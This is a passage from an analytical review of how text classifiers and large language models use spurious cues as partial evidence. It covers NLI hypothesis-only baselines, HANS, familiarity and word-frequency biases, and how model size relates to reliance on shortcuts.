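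### A test for partial evidence

Their arguments suggest three conditions under which a cue is valid partial evidence:

- The rest of the text leaves the label open.
- The correlation holds in the setting where the model is used.
- The cue changes the predicted probability by no more than its record in similar texts justifies.

The prediction for the "great surprise" review meets the first condition but clearly not the third.

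The first condition follows from how probabilities average. Let x be the text without the cue, z the cue and y the label. The probability p(y | x) is the average of p(y | x, z) over the possible values of z, weighted by how often each occurs with x. An average of probabilities can equal 1 only if every one of them is 1. So if the rest of the text already makes the label certain, the cue adds no information about it.

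The table applies this to a set of invented film reviews.

| Rest of the review | Positive without "Spielberg" | Positive with "Spielberg" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear praise | 100% | 100% |
| No clear opinion | 50% | 70% |
| Clear criticism | 0% | 0% |

A classifier that predicts star ratings should use the name when, and only when, the review expresses no clear opinion. If the classifier instead predicts what a reader can tell from the text, the right label for such a review is "unclear", and the name provides no evidence.

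Like Bansal and Sharma's artificial marker, the example also makes it harder to use minority groups to detect shortcuts. Of 100 unclear reviews that mention Spielberg, 70 are positive, so the most accurate classifier labels them all positive and gets the 30 negative ones wrong. Low accuracy on a minority group is good evidence of a defect only if the texts in that group make their labels clear. For unclear texts, one has to check whether reviews that the classifier rates as 70% likely to be positive are positive about 70% of the time.

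Whether a text determines its label also depends on the reader. Someone who doesn't know the word "tepid" can learn more from a director's name than someone who does. A cue can therefore be useful to a small model but unnecessary for a larger one that correctly interprets the rest of the sentence.

The three conditions concern only accuracy. An identity word could meet all three on a forum where the group it names is often abused, and a developer could still have good reason to exclude it. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the same exception for social biases, where they do not want models to fall back on a default.

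### Whether models ignore the premise

Partial evidence should count for less in natural language inference than in sentiment classification, because a hypothesis that the premise neither entails nor contradicts is labeled "neutral", however plausible it sounds. Words in the hypothesis that hint at the label should therefore not affect the prediction once a model has the premise. Hypothesis-only classifiers show that a model could do well on much of SNLI without the premise, but not that models given both sentences ignore the premise.

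In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare this to a person learning from exercises that allow cheating. Someone who sees only half of each exercise has to cheat, but someone who sees the whole exercise may still learn to do it properly.

To test this, they picked SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only network or a simple word-counting classifier had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a lush green field, so the correct label is contradiction. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment.

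The table shows how often RoBERTa-base, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, gave the new label. Each of the six changes had 50 examples.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. A word-counting classifier given both sentences scored only 16% on the edited pairs, so individual words did not predict the new labels, and the network was clearly using the premise.

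Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was 42% for neutral pairs that became entailments. SNLI's neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or intention, and the network may have kept treating such phrases as a sign of neutrality even after the premise was edited to confirm them. These edits may also have been harder to get right, since a premise needs a lot of detail to make someone's purpose certain. Srikanth and Rudinger ran a similar test with 300 examples from a related task, deciding whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and the network got about three quarters of them right.

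They conclude that a strong hypothesis-only score is just a warning sign. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) objects that this conclusion rests on only 600 hand-written examples and one network, and reports that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced every premise with "Something is happening." and checked whether RoBERTa could still predict the original labels. RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 points higher on hypotheses that are easy for a hypothesis-only classifier than on hard ones, where it did worse than random guessing. So the model had learned the cues. But the replacement premise gave it no other evidence, while the edited premises discussed above gave it good evidence against the cue. Both results are consistent with the model treating the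 wording of a hypothesis as a default that an informative premise usually overrides. Using that default is still a mistake here, because almost nothing follows from "Something is happening" and the right answer is therefore nearly always neutral.

These cues are unlikely to disappear from new datasets. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three language models, instead of crowd workers, wrote hypotheses for part of SNLI. BERT classifiers given only these hypotheses were 86% to 96% accurate, compared with 70% for Srikanth and Rudinger's hypothesis-only network on the original. The language models used much the same tricks as the workers. The paper notes that SNLI had many writers, so some of the increase may come from having only three, whose individual habits were less likely to cancel out.

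### What errors on HANS mean

RoBERTa-large did much worse on HANS than on MultiNLI's own high-overlap pairs, perhaps because of the unfamiliar grammar in HANS. Joshi and colleagues found an even larger gap with BERT-base. The table shows both models' accuracy on the non-entailment pairs.

| Network | HANS | High-overlap MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

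When the sentences resemble its training data, BERT-base labels more than four fifths of high-overlap pairs as non-entailment. The HANS column alone would suggest that it labels nearly all such pairs as entailment.

HANS includes unfamiliar sentences such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which leaves open whether the artists saw anybody. A competent reader can determine the label from the text, but a network that hasn't learned how "probably" changes a sentence can't, so it falls back on overlap, a cue that worked well in training. Its error on HANS comes from both missing grammar and a default that no longer works. More examples of the grammar would correct the first part, but a developer who saw only the low score might instead try to remove the overlap feature, a step that Joshi and colleagues found to be harmful.

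RoBERTa-large is the larger of the two networks and did better on both tests. It also had different pretraining, so size may not be the reason.

### Cues from pretraining

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggested showing a pretrained model only a few examples, or none, instead of a large training set where possible, so that it has less opportunity to learn the annotators' habits. They warned that pretraining could introduce its own spurious correlations. A year later, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found two such correlations in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B.

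The first is familiarity. The researchers asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and counted it as familiar if the model answered "true". They then replaced the verb phrase of the premise with a random one, so that the hypothesis almost never followed. One pair became "George Bush resided in Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The hypothesis is true, but it does not follow from the premise. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the hypothesis was familiar. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, which is too few to explain the increase.

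Familiarity strongly affected overall performance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on unmodified pairs where relying on familiarity gave the right answer and 10.8 where it gave the wrong one. LLaMA's score fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM's from 79.1 to 31.5. Replacing names with labels such as "location X" reduced the drop for all three models, which suggests that the names triggered recall of memorized information. Instructing the models to ignore that information made little difference.

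Familiarity is decent evidence that a statement is true, but the task was to decide whether the statement follows from the premise. The difference matters in practice. McKenna and colleagues imagine an employee asking about a company's rulebook and getting an answer the model remembers from some other text.

The second cue is word frequency. Specific verbs tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific verb often entails a general one, as "sprints" entails "runs". A rarer verb in the premise is therefore a hint that the premise entails the hypothesis. With the names masked and the premises random, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise had the rarer verb. The hint is useful only to a reader who doesn't know one of the verbs.

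*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes such errors formally. It treats the frequencies of names and associations in the pretraining text as prior probabilities, and defines a shortcut as an answer that these frequencies favour although the evidence in the prompt favours another. On this account, a model can start from what is common in its training text without error, but it goes wrong when it gives those frequencies more weight than the evidence in the prompt justifies, which is the third condition of the test above.

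### Evidence on model size

Larger models seem to use surface cues more selectively than smaller ones, although they still use some that carry no information. The clearest evidence comes from a task outside text classification. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare the sizes of things, such as the lengths of two rivers. Separately, they asked each model for the figures. Every model would have answered more comparisons correctly if it had followed its own figures.

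Three cues led the models to wrong answers: which item was more famous, which the question mentioned first, and which had a name associated with words like "longest". A logistic regression that used only these cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own figures did, but for the larger models the figures were the better predictor.

The larger models were also better at choosing when to use their figures. They tended to follow them when the two estimates were far enough apart for rough knowledge to suffice, and to follow the cues when the figures were unreliable. The gap between a model's two estimates was larger when it followed its figures than when it followed the cues, by 0.04 standard deviations for models with 1 billion parameters and 0.79 for those with 32 billion. This explains why two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did worse than much larger ones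 despite having more accurate figures. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that relying on a cue may be rational when one's knowledge is poor.

That description fits fame, since well-known cities do tend to be large. It does not justify using word order, because the researchers asked every question both ways round, so the order could not help predict the answer. Yet order influenced every model more than the other two cues did. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the model's preferred position. Prompting Qwen3 models to reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points, but some of them appeared to pick an answer first and then produce figures to justify it.

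A habit of answering "yes" or "no" regardless of the question is even less defensible, because it uses nothing in the text. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) measured this habit in four families of models. It tended to be weaker in larger models for Qwen 3 (a correlation of −0.89 between size and strength of the habit), Gemma 3 (−0.60) and Gemma 4 (−0.40), but stronger for DeepSeek-R1 (+0.50). It did not weaken steadily with size in any family.

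### Several cues at once

The most recent results for inference are less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) first looked for old shortcuts in GPT-5.1, a model they added in a later revision of the paper. They gave it 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with very similar sentences and 3,000 with very dissimilar ones, each set divided equally between the three labels. It answered "entailment" for 40.7% of the similar pairs and 24.7% of the dissimilar ones, when the right figure was 33.3% for both. This skew is small compared with BERT-base's on HANS.

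They then wrote pairs in which several cues pointed towards entailment, whatever the correct label. The five cues were high word overlap, similar meaning, a shorter hypothesis, a word such as "might", and a man in a mostly male occupation. The table shows accuracy in percent, with no examples in the prompt and no extended reasoning.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
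| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 65.5 | 49.6 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 86.3 | 76.2 | 68.6 | 53.2 |

The larger models mostly did better, but they come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Newer commercial models did little better with five cues. Even with extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.2%, GPT-5.1 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 63.4%.

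The five-cue scores probably exaggerate the problem, because a third of the labels are open to dispute. In a typical neutral pair, the premise describes what Alex, a constable, does without giving Alex's gender, and the hypothesis says that "he" might do it. Sun and colleagues label this neutral because a constable can be a woman. Many readers would take "he" to refer to Alex and would not call the pair neutral. A model that read the pronoun that way and got everything else right would score 66.7%, higher than any of the scores above.

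Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 70.7% to 87.9% with three cues but only from 55.8% to 57.1% with five. If the errors that remained with five cues came from hasty shortcuts, more reasoning should have reduced them too. Disagreement about the labels would explain why it barely helped.

The researchers could reply that assuming a constable is a man is the bias they wanted to measure. They have some evidence, since GPT-5.1 leaned towards "contradiction" when the hypothesis said "he" and the occupation was mostly female, so the occupation must have influenced the model's answers when it shouldn't have. Repeating the test with "she", or with the person's name in place of the pronoun, would show how much of the low score comes from the stereotype.

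### Sentiment and toxicity

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) varied model size on sentiment and toxicity classification, but only among models that are tiny by current standards. They compared BERT, which predicts the label from the text, with a version of GPT-2 that picks the label under which the text is most probable.

For sentiment, a language model rewrote film-review sentences in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English without changing the opinion. In the most extreme training set, 90% of the examples paired slang with praise and Shakespearean style with criticism. In the test set, style and opinion were unrelated. BERT and GPT-2 both got about 90% right overall, but in the group where each did worst, BERT's accuracy was about 27% and GPT-2's was close to zero. GPT-2 did worse than BERT at every size. The sentences still expressed a clear opinion,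 so the style should have added no information, and the errors count as a defect under the first condition.

The toxicity evaluation used CivilComments and measured accuracy in the group where the model was least accurate, with groups defined by the comment's label and an identity mentioned in it. The models in the table were not pretrained.

| Model | 3.3 million parameters | 30.3 million | 120.4 million |
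|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| GPT-2, scoring the whole text | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-2, predicting only the label | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% |

Accuracy in the worst group rose from the smallest model to the middle one and then changed less, so these results give no sign that larger models rely more on identity words. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

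The smallest GPT-2 probably scored 0.0% because it had learned to call every comment harmless, in which case it was not using identity words at all. Kasa and colleagues read the 0.0% as a sign of strong reliance on those words, but the model's other scores fit the simpler explanation. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, and its weighted F1, an average that takes both kinds of error into account, was 0.833. A program that called every comment harmless would get the same two scores if 88.6% of the comments were harmless.
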